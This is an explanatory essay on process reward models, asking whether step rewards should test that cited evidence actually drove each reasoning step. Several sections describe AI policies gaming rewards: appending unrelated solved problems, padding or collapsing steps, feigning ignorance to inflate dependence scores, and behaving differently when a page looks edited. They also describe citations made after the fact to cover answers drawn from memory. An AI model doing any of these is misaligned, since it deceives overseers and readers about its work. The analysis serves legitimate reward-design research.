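# Should process reward models check that cited evidence drives each reasoning step?

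## Process reward models and what it means for evidence to drive a step

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a language model's reasoning. A step can be a sentence, a line of algebra, or a search query together with its results. Developers use the scores to choose among several answers to the same question, or to train the language model that writes the answers, which researchers call the policy.

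The simpler signal is an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is right. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, writes it as 1 if a checker accepts the answer and 0 if not, and writes a process reward as a sum with one term for every step. Outcome rewards are easy to compute when a program can check the answers. But they don't show which step of a long solution went wrong, and a right answer gets the full reward even when the reasoning behind it is nonsense.

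Research on step scores began with school mathematics. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) found that feedback on steps and feedback on final answers led to similar rates of wrong answers. However, a model trained only on final answers made a mistake somewhere in the working of 12.4% of its right answers, against 3.8% for one trained with step feedback. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), a PRM trained on 800,000 human judgements of single steps picked out correct solutions to harder problems more reliably than a scorer trained on outcomes. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) then replaced the human judges with an automatic procedure.

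### Where step scores come from

Most PRMs are language models with an added output that produces a number between 0 and 1. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard form, in which the PRM takes the question and the steps written so far and scores the latest step. Some PRMs write a short critique before scoring, but they use the same input. Training a PRM to score steps requires many labeled steps.

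People can supply the labels. Lightman's team had labellers mark each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral, with neutral for cases such as a step that is technically valid but misleading. Uesato's annotators marked only the first major mistake, meaning a step that states something false or that someone would have to undo before reaching the solution. Every step before it counted as correct, and that step and all later ones counted as incorrect. Both methods are slow and need people who can follow the mathematics.

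Math-Shepherd judges a step by whether a model can reach the known right answer from it. It cuts the solution off after that step, has a model finish it eight times, and counts how many of the eight continuations reach that answer. The "hard" label is 1 if any of them does, and the "soft" label is the fraction that do, so three successes out of eight give a hard label of 1 and a soft label of 0.375. No person has to label the steps. But a model can recover from a wrong step or make a mistake after a correct one. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) object in *The Weakest Link Tells It All* that such a label reflects the expected success of the continuations rather than the correctness of the step itself, which makes the actual error hard to find.

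The remaining common source of labels is another language model acting as judge. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared all three sources. They trained one PRM on each kind of label and tested it on ProcessBench, where the task is to find the first wrong step in a solution, if there is one. The score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed and on flawless solutions. The PRM trained on labels from continuations scored 40.1, the one trained on labels from a model judge 46.5, and the one trained on human labels 56.5, although the human set was less than a third the size of the other two. But when the same PRMs had to pick the best of eight whole answers, the one trained on continuation labels came out slightly ahead and the one trained on human labels came last, with all three within about one percentage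 point.

All three kinds of label concern whether a step is correct or promising, and none records what produced the step.

### How step scores choose answers and train models

To choose among answers, a developer has the model write several, scores every step of each, and combines the step scores into one number per answer. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step scores, which gives the PRM's estimate of the probability that every step is correct. Wang and colleagues used the lowest step score. These methods can select different answers. Suppose one answer has four steps scored 0.8, and another has three steps scored 0.95 and one scored 0.6. Multiplying the scores selects the second answer (0.51 against 0.41), while using the lowest score selects the first (0.8 against 0.6).

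In reinforcement learning, the policy writes an answer, receives a reward, and is updated to make well-rewarded text more likely. With a PRM, it receives a reward at the end of each step instead of a single reward at the end of the answer. Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way and raised its accuracy on school word problems from 77.9% to 84.1%. The same training with an outcome-trained scorer reached 81.8%.

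A common method for such training is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and which Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, describe as widely used for reasoning models. GRPO compares several attempts at one question. For each question the policy writes a group of attempts (64 in the original work), and each attempt receives a reward. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each attempt, the number that sets how strongly the update pushes that attempt's probability up or down:

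advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If one of four attempts is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The right attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all four were right, every reward would equal the mean, so the rewards would contribute nothing to the update.

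*VeriGate* (2026) points out that outcome rewards give every step of an attempt the same advantage, whether the step is good or bad. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version for step scores. A PRM scores every step of every attempt, the algorithm normalises these scores across the group, and each token (a word or piece of a word) receives the sum of the normalised scores for the steps that end at or after it. In both versions, training depends only on differences in the scores, so it treats two attempts with the same scores alike, however differently the policy arrived at them.

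### Support and dependence

Outside mathematics, reasoning often relies on sources. A search assistant fetches pages, adds them to its context (the text a model has available when it writes) and cites them in its answer. Suppose a user asks when the library on Tarn Street opened. The assistant retrieves five pages and writes, "The library opened in 1911 [2]." A PRM has to score that sentence as a step.

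Citation support means that page 2 backs the claim, whether or not the assistant used it. A reader can check this from the page and the sentence alone. Evidence dependence means that the sentence would have been different, or less likely, if page 2 had been absent or different. Let s be the sentence, e be page 2, and c be the rest of the context. Dependence is a comparison between P(s | c, e), the probability that the policy writes the sentence with page 2 in place, and P(s | c, e′), the probability that it writes the same sentence when e′, an altered page or an empty slot, replaces page 2.

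Suppose the assistant gives 1911 with probability 0.98 when page 2 is present. If the probability drops to 0.10 without the page, the answer depended on that page. If it drops only to 0.95, the assistant could get the date elsewhere, either from the other four pages or from parametric memory, which is information stored in the model during training. A citation is post-rationalised if the model did not draw the claim from the cited source.

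The paper that named this behaviour, *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024), calls a citation faithful only if the document was in the context, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. Estimates of how often models' citations are unfaithful vary with the test, from up to 57% in that paper's experiment to about one in seven on Wikipedia-based questions in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026).

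### One sentence, four histories

Support and dependence can each be present or absent, which gives four cases. In all four, the assistant writes the same sentence with the same citation, and the library did open in 1911.

| Case | What page 2 contains | Where the date came from | What a reader of the page and the sentence can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported and used | The library opened to readers in 1911 | Page 2 | Supported |
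| Supported, not used | The library opened to readers in 1911 | Memory | Supported |
| Used, not supporting | Builders laid the foundation stone in 1911 | Page 2, misread | Not supported |
| Neither | The library's opening hours | Memory | Not supported |

When the page supports the claim and the assistant used it, the citation is what a trusting reader assumes it is. If the date on the page were changed from 1911 to 1921, the assistant would write 1921. When the page supports the claim but the assistant did not use it, the same change would leave the answer at 1911, possibly with a citation to a page that now contradicts it. In the foundation-stone case, the assistant took the date from page 2, so deleting that page would remove the date, but a page about when building started does not establish when the library opened. In the last case, the assistant already had the date and cited a page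 that happened to mention the library.

How many of these four cases a PRM can tell apart from text alone depends on which text it reads. If it reads the question and the sentence with its "[2]", but not page 2, it can't tell any of them apart, because its input is identical in all four. If it also reads page 2, it can tell the two supported cases from the two unsupported ones. It also has a clue for telling the unsupported cases apart, since the number 1911 appears on the foundation-stone page but not on the page of opening hours. The clue isn't conclusive, because an assistant with the date in memory might have cited the foundation-stone page too.

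When the cited document supports a step, nothing in the text shows whether the model used the document or relied on memory. Wallat and colleagues make the same point with a question about the capital of Germany. A model that read "Berlin" in a document produces the same output as one that remembered it and then looked for a match. The two differ in what they would have written if the document had been different. A PRM might still learn a rule of thumb, such as that dates of famous events usually come from memory and dates of obscure ones from the document. It would then be guessing from the type of sentence, and it would be wrong wherever the policy being trained departs from the pattern.

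Wallat and colleagues argue that a citation the model did not use can do harm even when the claim is true and the cited page supports it, because readers take a citation as an account of where the statement came from. In law or medicine, where the documents are complex and simple fact-checking is difficult, they argue that a model that answers from memory while appearing to follow the documents invites misplaced trust. The practical worry is that an assistant that ignores its sources can look reliable until a page changes, and then miss the new information.

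### The question and the answers on offer

When a policy cites evidence for a step, should the reward for that step depend on a test of whether the step would have changed had the evidence been different, as well as on whether the step is correct and the evidence supports it? Evidence here means anything in the input that the policy presents as a basis for the step, such as a retrieved passage, part of an image or an earlier line of the written reasoning.

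Cited evidence can be given a support check or a causal check. A support check tests whether the claim follows from the source. An entailment model, which estimates whether one text follows from another, or a language model acting as judge can do this in a single reading. A causal check requires an intervention, a deliberate change to the input to see how the output changes. For example, the tester can remove the page, replace it or alter its date, then run the policy again or recompute how likely the original step is. Editing a context can also shift the output for reasons unrelated to the evidence, so a causal check requires a control run, a matched run without the change of interest. Khan and Bhuyan subtract the rate in the control run from the rate after the edit and count only the difference. Either kind of check can enter training as an extra term in the reward or as a gate, a rule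 that withholds one reward, such as credit for a right answer, unless the step passes another check.

One of four broad answers to this question is to add causal checks. Khan and Bhuyan argue for this after finding that search agents trained with rewards for correct answers cite no more faithfully than the model they started from. They conclude that faithfulness has to be rewarded and measured directly. Their result shows that outcome rewards leave the problem in place, but it would take training experiments to find out whether a causal reward would remove it.

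A more modest answer is to add a check that the cited evidence supports each step, without testing whether it drove the step. Most citation evaluation already works this way. This approach is practical because readers mainly need claims that their sources support, and reading a page takes less work than running the policy again. However, it can't distinguish supported steps that the evidence drove from those it didn't.

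Others would replace learned judgement of steps with a rule or a tool wherever one can do the job. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) objects that a PRM, as a learned verifier, is opaque and open to gaming, problems that answer-checking had removed. It replaces the PRM with programmatic checks derived from the declared type of each operation. *LeanPRM* (2026) keeps a learned verifier that reads ordinary mathematical prose, but trains it on step labels produced by the proof checker Lean. These methods need steps with formal content; a program can confirm that a quoted phrase occurs on page 2, but a proof checker can't establish when a library opened.

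The last answer is to leave steps unrewarded. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained a reasoning model with GRPO, using 16 attempts per question, and rewarded only correct answers and a required format. The company declined to use learned reward models for reasoning, whether of outcomes or of steps, because it had seen reward hacking in large-scale training, where the policy raises the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which traces the project's decisions, adds that the team had tried PRMs and found it hard to define a step in general reasoning or judge whether one was correct. The approach worked very well for mathematics, code and logic, and accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. But in those fields a right answer is most of what anyone wants. In the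 Tarn Street example, the search assistant reaches the right answer, 1911, in all four cases, so an outcome reward would score them equally.

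## What removing or changing the evidence can show, in theory

To reward evidence dependence, a tester needs a number for each step. The usual choice is the difference between two log-probabilities:

score = log p(step | evidence) − log p(step | evidence removed or replaced)

The tester can measure the evidence's effect without having the policy write the step again. A language model gives every token a probability based on the preceding text, so the tester can feed it the finished sentence with and without the cited page, add up the tokens' log-probabilities each time, and subtract the second total from the first. With natural logarithms, a difference of s means that the text was e^s times as likely with the evidence as without it. *SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2025) scores citations this way, deleting the cited sentences. *LIFT* (Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025)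 applies the subtraction to written reasoning. It replaces one step with an irrelevant fact, lets the model continue from there, and measures how far the probability of the model's original answer falls.

Some invented probabilities show how the score behaves.

| Case | Probability with all the evidence | Probability after removal | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure date, given on one page | 0.90 | 0.05 | 2.89 |
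| Date the model already knows | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Two pages give the date, one removed | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| Two pages give the date, both removed | 0.95 | 0.10 | 2.25 |

The opening year of the library on Tarn Street is an obscure date. The page makes the sentence 18 times as likely, so the score is 2.89. Now suppose the user asks when people first landed on the Moon, and the assistant answers 1969 and cites a page that gives that year. The policy's closed-book probability for the answer, meaning its probability without any documents, is 0.90, and the page raises it to 0.95. The citation is proper but scores only 0.05. Because no probability exceeds 1, the score can't exceed the negative logarithm of the closed-book probability, which here is 0.11.

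A high score is good evidence that the page made the step more likely. A low score is ambiguous, because the policy may have ignored the page, or it may have read the year there but already known it. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) encountered this ambiguity in *Cited but Unused*, when they compared ten ways of detecting claims that came from memory. The best method compared the model's predictions with and without the retrieved passages at the exact token in dispute. Its average AUROC was 0.79, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. They still judged it too inaccurate to act on, because it measures what the model knew rather than what it used. Comparing whole sentences gave only 0.67 to 0.70, presumably because most of the words in a sentence like "The library opened in 1911" would be likely with or without the page.

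### Necessity and sufficiency

The score so far measures whether evidence is necessary, meaning that the step becomes unlikely without it. Evidence is sufficient if the step stays likely when everything else is removed. Chuang and colleagues measure sufficiency as log p(step | cited text only) − log p(step | full context), and add it to the necessity score to get their reward. If the policy writes "1911" with probability 0.90 given all five pages and 0.88 given page 2 alone, the sufficiency score is −0.02, so page 2 is enough.

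The sufficiency score also fails when the policy already knows a fact, because any page then looks sufficient. If the tester keeps only a page about gardening, the policy still answers 1969 to the Moon question with probability 0.90, and the gardening page gets a sufficiency score of −0.05. The necessity score is correctly low for the gardening page, since removing it changes nothing, but it is almost as low for the page that states the date.

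### When either of two pages is enough

Suppose pages 2 and 4 both give the library's opening year. Removing either page alone lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.94, so each page scores 0.01, as if neither mattered. Removing both lowers the probability to 0.10.

Philosophers of causation call this overdetermination. Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, trace the difficulty to Hume's idea that a cause is something without which the effect would not have existed, which lawyers use as the "but-for" test. Halpern and Pearl imagine two arsonists who drop lit matches in a dry forest, where either match alone would burn the whole forest down. If either match were removed, the forest would still burn, so by this test neither match caused the fire.

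Their remedy is to look for dependence under a contingency. If the second arsonist had never lit a match, whether the forest burned would depend on the first match. Their definition allows such contingencies as long as they don't disturb the process that leads from the cause to the effect, so each match counts as a cause. The equivalent for citations is to test page 2 with page 4 already deleted. Deleting page 2 then lowers the probability from 0.94 to 0.10, which gives page 2 a score of 2.24.

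*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) later tightened the rule so that other facts may be held only at their actual values. The second match was lit, so we can't hold it unlit while testing the first. On this version, the two matches together are the cause of the fire and each is only part of it, which corresponds to removing both pages as a group. According to *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (Beckers, 2021), philosophers and AI researchers have written dozens of papers trying to improve on Pearl's account. A citation check doesn't need to settle the dispute, because under both versions the pages can matter in a way that removing them one at a time can't detect.

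Preemption, a related puzzle, is a more serious problem for deletion tests. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) treats it and overdetermination as the two standard test cases. In Halpern's example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first. Intuitively, Suzy's throw is the cause, but a model that records only who threw can't distinguish her role from Billy's, so Halpern has to add variables for whose rock hit. Similarly, a policy might take the year from page 2 and not use page 4. Deleting page 2, page 4 or both could give exactly the same numbers as if it had used page 4 and not page 2. A tester would need some record of what happened inside the network to tell which page the policy used.

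In the Moon landing example, as with the two arsonists, either cause could be enough on its own, because the model could answer from the passage or from parametric memory. Editing the context can't delete the memory, but testers can make the two sources disagree. Abbas and colleagues replaced a value in the retrieved passages with a false one and checked which value the model gave. This shows which source the model follows when the two conflict, but both may have contributed to the answer before the edit. The test also requires changing every copy of the value. In an early version, the team edited the passages but not their titles, and the true values left in the titles roughly doubled the rate at which models seemed to answer from memory.

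Duplicates are common in real documents. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) found that for 19.5% of the questions tested on long PDFs, a needed fact also appeared outside the location marked as the evidence. For questions about financial reports, in a slightly larger sample, the share was 54%. The researchers then gave models six-page inputs that always contained a duplicate and covered parts of the pages with grey boxes. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had answered 29 of these questions correctly before anything was covered. Covering only the marked evidence left 86% of those answers correct, while covering every copy left 31% correct. Across four models, 41% to 56% of the initially correct answers stayed correct when only the marked evidence was covered but became wrong when every copy was. These figures come from 25 to 32 answers per model, all chosen because a duplicate existed, so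 they show how badly one-at-a-time removal can fail on duplicated facts rather than how often it fails overall.

### Removing the group or sharing the credit

Removing pages as a group corrects the score for duplicated facts. With pages 2 and 4 both removed, the score is 2.25, and the policy gets credit for relying on the documents. But the group is hard to find. Yuan and colleagues had a model extract the fact, search the document for passages that might repeat it, and check each one. At page level, this found 55% of the copies, and 68% of the matches it accepted were real copies. Masking the passages it found still closed 78% of the gap between masking one location and masking every known copy. Plain matching of numbers and phrases found more copies, but it masked three times the area, because a figure such as "41%" also appears in unrelated places.

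Group removal also depends on a support check. Someone has to establish that pages 2 and 4 state the same fact before grouping them, so mistakes in judging support carry over into the causal score. Because the score belongs to the group, the policy gets the same score whichever of the two pages it cites. That seems acceptable if the reader only needs a page that states the fact, but the score doesn't show which page the policy used.

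Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit, give each page its own score. For every order in which the pages could enter the context, the tester records how much each page raises the log-probability when it is added, then averages these increases for each page. With two duplicate pages, the first to enter adds 2.24 and the second adds 0.01, so each gets an average of about 1.13. The scores add up to the full effect of 2.25, a property that *Revisiting RAG Retrievers* (2026) uses to divide credit among search systems.

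An exact calculation requires testing every combination of pages, which means 32 combinations for five pages and more than a million for twenty. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) describes it as feasible only for small numbers of documents. Each page's share also shrinks as more pages give the same fact. If five equally good pages give the date, each gets 0.45, so a reward based on these shares would be lower for citing a widely reported fact than for citing one with a single source. Yuan and colleagues found a similar drop with ContextCite, which estimates each passage's effect from many random deletions. When the input contained a duplicate, the marked passage scored about a third as much as it did for facts without one.

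### Why feigned ignorance pays

A policy can raise its score by making the step more likely with the page or less likely without it. On the Moon question, raising the probability with the page from 0.95 to 1 would add only 0.05 to the score. Lowering the closed-book probability from 0.90 to 0.30 would raise the score from 0.05 to 1.15. The policy would still answer 1969 with probability 0.95 when it has the page, but its answers without the page would be much worse. A policy that has learned to withhold the date gets the same score as one that never knew it.

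How strongly training pushes a model to lower the closed-book probability depends on the method. If the developer directly optimises the difference between the probabilities with and without the evidence, so that updates flow through both terms, lowering the closed-book probability works as well as raising the probability with the evidence. GRPO pushes less directly, because it compares attempts that the same policy wrote at the same stage of training. If two attempts contain the same sentence after the same text, that sentence has the same closed-book probability in both, so neither gains an advantage from it.

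But attempts can differ in what they write before the scored step. For example, one might open with "I know nothing about this beyond the pages supplied." That sentence stays in the context when the tester removes the page, and may well make "1969" less likely there, which gives the attempt a higher score than its rivals. An attempt can also gain by repeating the page's exact wording or adding incidental details from it, since such text is improbable without the page even when it doesn't help answer the question. Citing more text can also raise the score, because the test removes everything a step cites. When Chuang and colleagues used their score to pick among candidate citations, lifting the limit on length raised the average citation from 93 to 122 tokens. Only training experiments can settle whether policies learn to feign ignorance.

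One defence is to compute both probabilities with a frozen copy of the model, saved before training. Even if the policy's own closed-book probability falls to 0.30, the frozen copy's stays at 0.90 and the score stays at 0.05. This removes the reward for forgetting. It doesn't stop the other tricks, because the frozen copy receives the same text as the policy, including any opening declaration of ignorance, and also assigns low probability to the copied phrases without the page.

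The frozen copy's scores also stop reflecting the policy as training changes it. Suppose the training questions include the one about Tarn Street, and after many repetitions the policy has memorised the answer. Its closed-book probability has risen from 0.05 to 0.90, so with the page at 0.95 its real dependence score is 0.05. The frozen copy still gives a score of 2.89 because it has not memorised the date. The frozen copy's score can also be too low. If it could already supply a date without the page, a policy that has learned to read every page carefully gets almost no credit for that date.

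Once the copy is frozen, the score depends only on the question, the pages and the words of the attempt. Two policies that write the same text get the same score, even if one took the date from the page and the other from memory. An ordinary PRM given the cited page has the same limitation. The frozen score measures how much the page would help a reader with the original model's knowledge predict the step. That may be worth rewarding, but it doesn't show whether the policy depended on the evidence.

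Updating the copy every so often would reduce the lag, but each new copy would also lack any knowledge the policy had lost by then. A developer could instead score with the live policy and test it separately on questions without documents. A drop in closed-book accuracy would suggest that the policy was earning reward by forgetting what it knew.

### Unnatural inputs and misread pages

Every causal check relies on altered text, and the model may react to the alteration itself. Swaroop and colleagues discarded cases with scores above 8, where the original answer had become about 3,000 times less likely, because the text in those cases was typically incoherent. Taken at face value, those cases would have been their strongest findings of dependence. Control runs help estimate the size of this problem. When Yuan and colleagues covered random lines of the same total area, between 3.7% and 10.1%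 of the answers changed.

How much a model appears to rely on the evidence also depends on how plausible the edit is. Abbas and colleagues varied how far a false date lay from the true one. A 7-billion-parameter model appeared to answer from memory in 4.6% of cases when the date shifted by 2 to 5 years, and in 16.3% when it shifted by 120 to 200 years. The model and the questions were the same, so any measured rate of dependence applies only to edits of a given size. Their largest model, with 14 billion parameters, often noticed the change. In about a quarter of its cases, it gave the date from the passage, stated the date it remembered and objected that the source looked wrong. This is sensible, but it means the test partly measures how a model treats a suspicious document. A policy that can recognise edited pages could also learn to follow them closely during checks and answer from memory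 the rest of the time.

Even a perfect measure of dependence would not show that a step is correct. In the foundation-stone case, the assistant depends on page 2 but misreads it. If the page raises the probability of the assistant's sentence from 0.05 to 0.90, the score is 2.89, the same as for a correct reading with the same probabilities. The causal score therefore can't catch the mistake, though a support check would.

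False sources create a worse incentive. Suppose a page wrongly dates the Moon landing to 1970. The policy's probability of writing 1969 falls from 0.90 to 0.60, so the correct answer scores −0.41. Its probability of writing 1970 rises from 0.01 to 0.35, so the wrong answer scores 3.56. A reward for dependence alone would train the policy to copy its source's answer, right or wrong, and the wrong answer would pass a support check because it matches the cited page. Only a reward for the right answer, or a comparison with other sources, counters this incentive.

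### Where a claim came from, or where to check it

Whether this is worth measuring depends on what a citation is for. In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) distinguish two purposes. A corroborative attribution points to a source that supports the claim. It doesn't depend on the model, so another model that wrote the same sentence could keep the same citation. A contributive attribution points to a source that influenced the output. Worledge and colleagues define it for training documents, by asking what would change if the model had never trained on one. Chuang and colleagues apply the idea to pages in the context and hold that citations should point to what the model used.

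Corroboration is enough for a reader who wants to confirm when the library opened, because they can open page 2 and find the date. Worledge and colleagues say the same of question answering and fact-checking, and add that a few good sources suffice. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how AI agents keep track of evidence, defines a citation as the agent's assertion that a source supports a claim. By that definition, the Moon-landing citation is correct even if the model supplied the year from memory. Similarly, a historian who has known a date for decades still looks up a reference for the footnote. A reward of 0.05 for citing a source for a fact the model already knew would give the policy little reason to cite well-known facts.

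The case for provenance starts from the fact that readers don't open every source. A page that independently agrees with the model's memory gives the reader two grounds for the claim instead of one, so Abbas and colleagues go too far when they argue that a passage has no confirmatory power if it agrees with a claim it did not produce. The better argument is that a model can choose a source because it matches what the model remembers, even when most of the retrieved sources disagree. Suppose four of the five retrieved pages say that the library opened in 1912 and one says 1911. A policy that remembers 1911 and looks for a match will cite the page that says 1911. A reader who opens only that page will find the claim supported and won't learn that the other four disagree. A checker that reads all five pages could catch this without removing or changing any evidence, but one that reads only the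 cited page could not.

Provenance matters more directly to people who correct or update a system. If an assistant gives a wrong date, its developer needs to know whether to fix the page or retrain the model. For legal drafting, Worledge and colleagues want both kinds of attribution. A lawyer needs sources showing that a rental contract complies with local law, and also needs to know whether the draft borrowed its terms from contracts written for another state. For medical question answering, they mainly want evidence that clinicians can check, and see a role for contributive attribution in tracing wrong answers. Wallat and colleagues put more weight on provenance in medicine because the documents are hard to check. The two groups disagree largely about how much checking readers can and will do.

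Wallat and colleagues also accept that a faithful citation may fail a removal test. On their account, if someone alters the cited page, the model should either change its statement or reach it by another route, such as a different page or its own memory, so an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the original citation was unfaithful. When the answer did come from memory, they want the model to cite itself or omit the citation, which would leave the reader without a page to check. The assistant could still give the reader a page by writing that it remembers the date and that page 2 agrees. But a tester who wanted to reward such honest labels couldn't use the removal score to identify them, because the score is 0.05 whether the policy remembered the date or read it.

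## Tests of what process reward models respond to

Researchers can also remove or replace part of what a PRM reads and measure how much its score changes, which shows what the score depends on. These tests can show whether a PRM would penalise a step that doesn't fit its evidence, but they don't test the policy, so they can't show whether it used that evidence. Nearly all of these tests use mathematics, where the evidence for a step is the question and the earlier lines of the solution.

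### Removing the question or changing its numbers

*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested four open reward models. Three were PRMs: Skywork-o1-Open-PRM in two sizes (1.5 and 7 billion parameters) and an 8-billion-parameter PRM built on Llama 3.1. The fourth, also built on Llama 3.1, scores only whole answers. The questions came from five collections, from school word problems (GSM8K) to olympiad problems (OlympiadBench). To measure how edits changed scores, the researchers had a policy model write 32 solutions to each question, then scored each solution with the smaller Skywork model before and after an edit.

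Of the changes to the question, deleting it changed the scores least, swapping in a different question changed them more, and replacing its numbers with random ones changed them most, especially on GSM8K. Cutting steps from the solution generally had a larger effect than deleting the question, and keeping only the final answer had the largest effect. The paper plots these changes without giving averages, but it reports accuracy on a related task, in which the reward model picks the best of several answers. The table shows this accuracy in per cent, averaged over four of the collections.

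| What the PRM read | Skywork 1.5B, best of 16 | Llama PRM 8B, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (one answer, no PRM) | 64.4 | 24.8 |
| Question and full solution | 66.5 | 33.0 |
| Solution without the question | 66.1 | 31.1 |
| Question, first half of the steps cut | 65.5 | 30.8 |
| Question, second half of the steps cut | 64.6 | 29.7 |
| Solution with a different question | 65.4 | 23.2 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly track whether a solution is consistent with itself and, when the question is included, with the question. They take the small drop in performance without the question as a sign that the models recognise well-formed solutions but don't follow how a solution derives from its question.

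The deletion result is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because solutions usually restate the problem. One that begins "The train covers 120 km in 2 hours" already gives the PRM most of the question, so deleting the question removes little information. Changing the numbers makes the question conflict with the solution, and the score then moves a lot, as it should, because the solution no longer answers the question. The Skywork PRM also raised accuracy by only 2.1 points to begin with, so any edit had little gain to remove. The Llama PRM is more informative because, given the wrong question, it chose worse answers than the policy produced without a PRM. Its score therefore clearly depended on the question when there was one.

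The tests therefore show that these PRMs compare the solution with the question. Like other support checks, this comparison can't distinguish a remembered solution from one the policy worked out.

### Rewording, swapped questions and false assumptions

A good PRM should keep its score the same when an edit leaves the reasoning intact and lower it when an edit breaks the reasoning. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested whether the 7-billion-parameter Skywork PRM and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B do both. They had GPT-4o edit solutions from ProcessBench in several ways and checked that each edit did what they intended. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the table gives the average change in score.

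| Edit | Qwen PRM | Skywork PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Steps reworded | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Question deleted | −0.07 | −0.20 |
| Question swapped for another | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| False assumption inserted in a step | −0.78 | −0.15 |

Rewording the steps hardly affected the scores, and neither did making them longer or shorter. The effect of broken reasoning varied much more. Inserting a false assumption cut the Qwen PRM's score by 0.78 on average, but this average combines drops of a full point with many that were close to zero. The Skywork PRM mostly did not penalize the false assumptions.

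The results for swapped questions are hard to interpret because the paper's text and averages conflict. According to the text, Skywork's scores typically fell by about 0.8 and Qwen's hardly changed, but the averages show a larger fall for Qwen. Either way, at least one of the PRMs often gave a high score to a solution to a different problem. The averages also limit how far Xu's ordering generalises, because deleting the question lowered the Skywork PRM's scores as much as swapping it did.

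In one example of a false assumption, the edited step in a problem about remainders adds the assumption that two numbers are both greater than 20, and the solution then continues as before. A strict PRM should give this step a low score because nothing in the problem justifies the assumption. The later lines shown don't use the assumption either, so deleting it would probably leave them about as likely as before, and a dependence test would identify it as unused. A low PRM score wouldn't show that the assumption is unused, and a PRM that gives the step a high score may have failed to detect the assumption.

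### Training a policy on the score

Small flaws in a PRM matter more when a policy trains on its scores. Tiwari and colleagues used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on problems from AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition, with a PRM's score as the only reward. With the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3–4%. With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy dropped to zero. That policy had stopped attempting the problems and wrote only a single sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step, which contains no mistake for a PRM to detect.

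To see what the other policy had learned, the researchers reworded its solutions to AIME 2025 problems while keeping the mathematics. Training had raised the average PRM score on these problems from 0.246 to 0.641, and rewording lowered it to 0.472. The researchers attribute the lost 0.169, which is 43% of the 0.395 gained in training, to style. The other 57% survived rewording, but accuracy on the training problems stayed near zero, so much of it probably came from incorrect mathematical content that the PRM scored highly.

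The task was hard for such a small policy. A model that almost never solves a problem gives the PRM few correct solutions to reward. An outcome reward would also have taught it little, because GRPO gets no training signal from a group of attempts that all fail. The experiment shows how far reward can diverge from accuracy, but the gap might have been smaller with a stronger policy.

A dependence check would catch the Qwen-trained policy's one-sentence response. That sentence is about as likely after any other question, so swapping the question would barely change its probability, and the check would score it near zero. The check would be less useful against the Skywork-trained policy, because its elaborate wrong solutions presumably take their numbers from the question.

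In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) found three more ways to exploit step rewards. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy using judgements from PRMs that assess each step in writing and then give a verdict on the answer.

- **Appended solutions.** With no rules on format, the policy attempted the set problem and then added an unrelated problem that it could solve. The PRM graded the added problem and gave full marks. The reward reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 training steps, and accuracy on test problems fell almost to zero.
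- **Added steps.** One reward put 40% of its weight on the share of steps that the PRM marked correct and 60% on the verdict. Suppose a failed solution has four correct steps out of five. It earns 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. Splitting simple sums into more steps, so that 19 out of 20 are correct, raises this to 0.38 with the same mistake and the same wrong answer. In one of the paper's examples, a solution grew from 19 steps to 39 during training.
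- **Collapse to one step.** Another reward divided each step's credit by the number of steps. Ten correct steps then earn 0.1 each, while a single step that contains the whole solution earns 1. The policy learned to write one step.

Of these exploits, an evidence check would help only with the appended problem. That problem has nothing to do with the user's question, so swapping the question would expose it, as would a rule that allows one answer and nothing after it. An extra step such as "3 + 4 = 7" follows from the line before it and depends on it, so it would pass both a support check and a causal check. Adding and merging steps exploit the formula that turns step scores into a reward, and a causal score would be open to the same exploits if a developer averaged it over steps in the same way.

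### Why wrong steps get high scores

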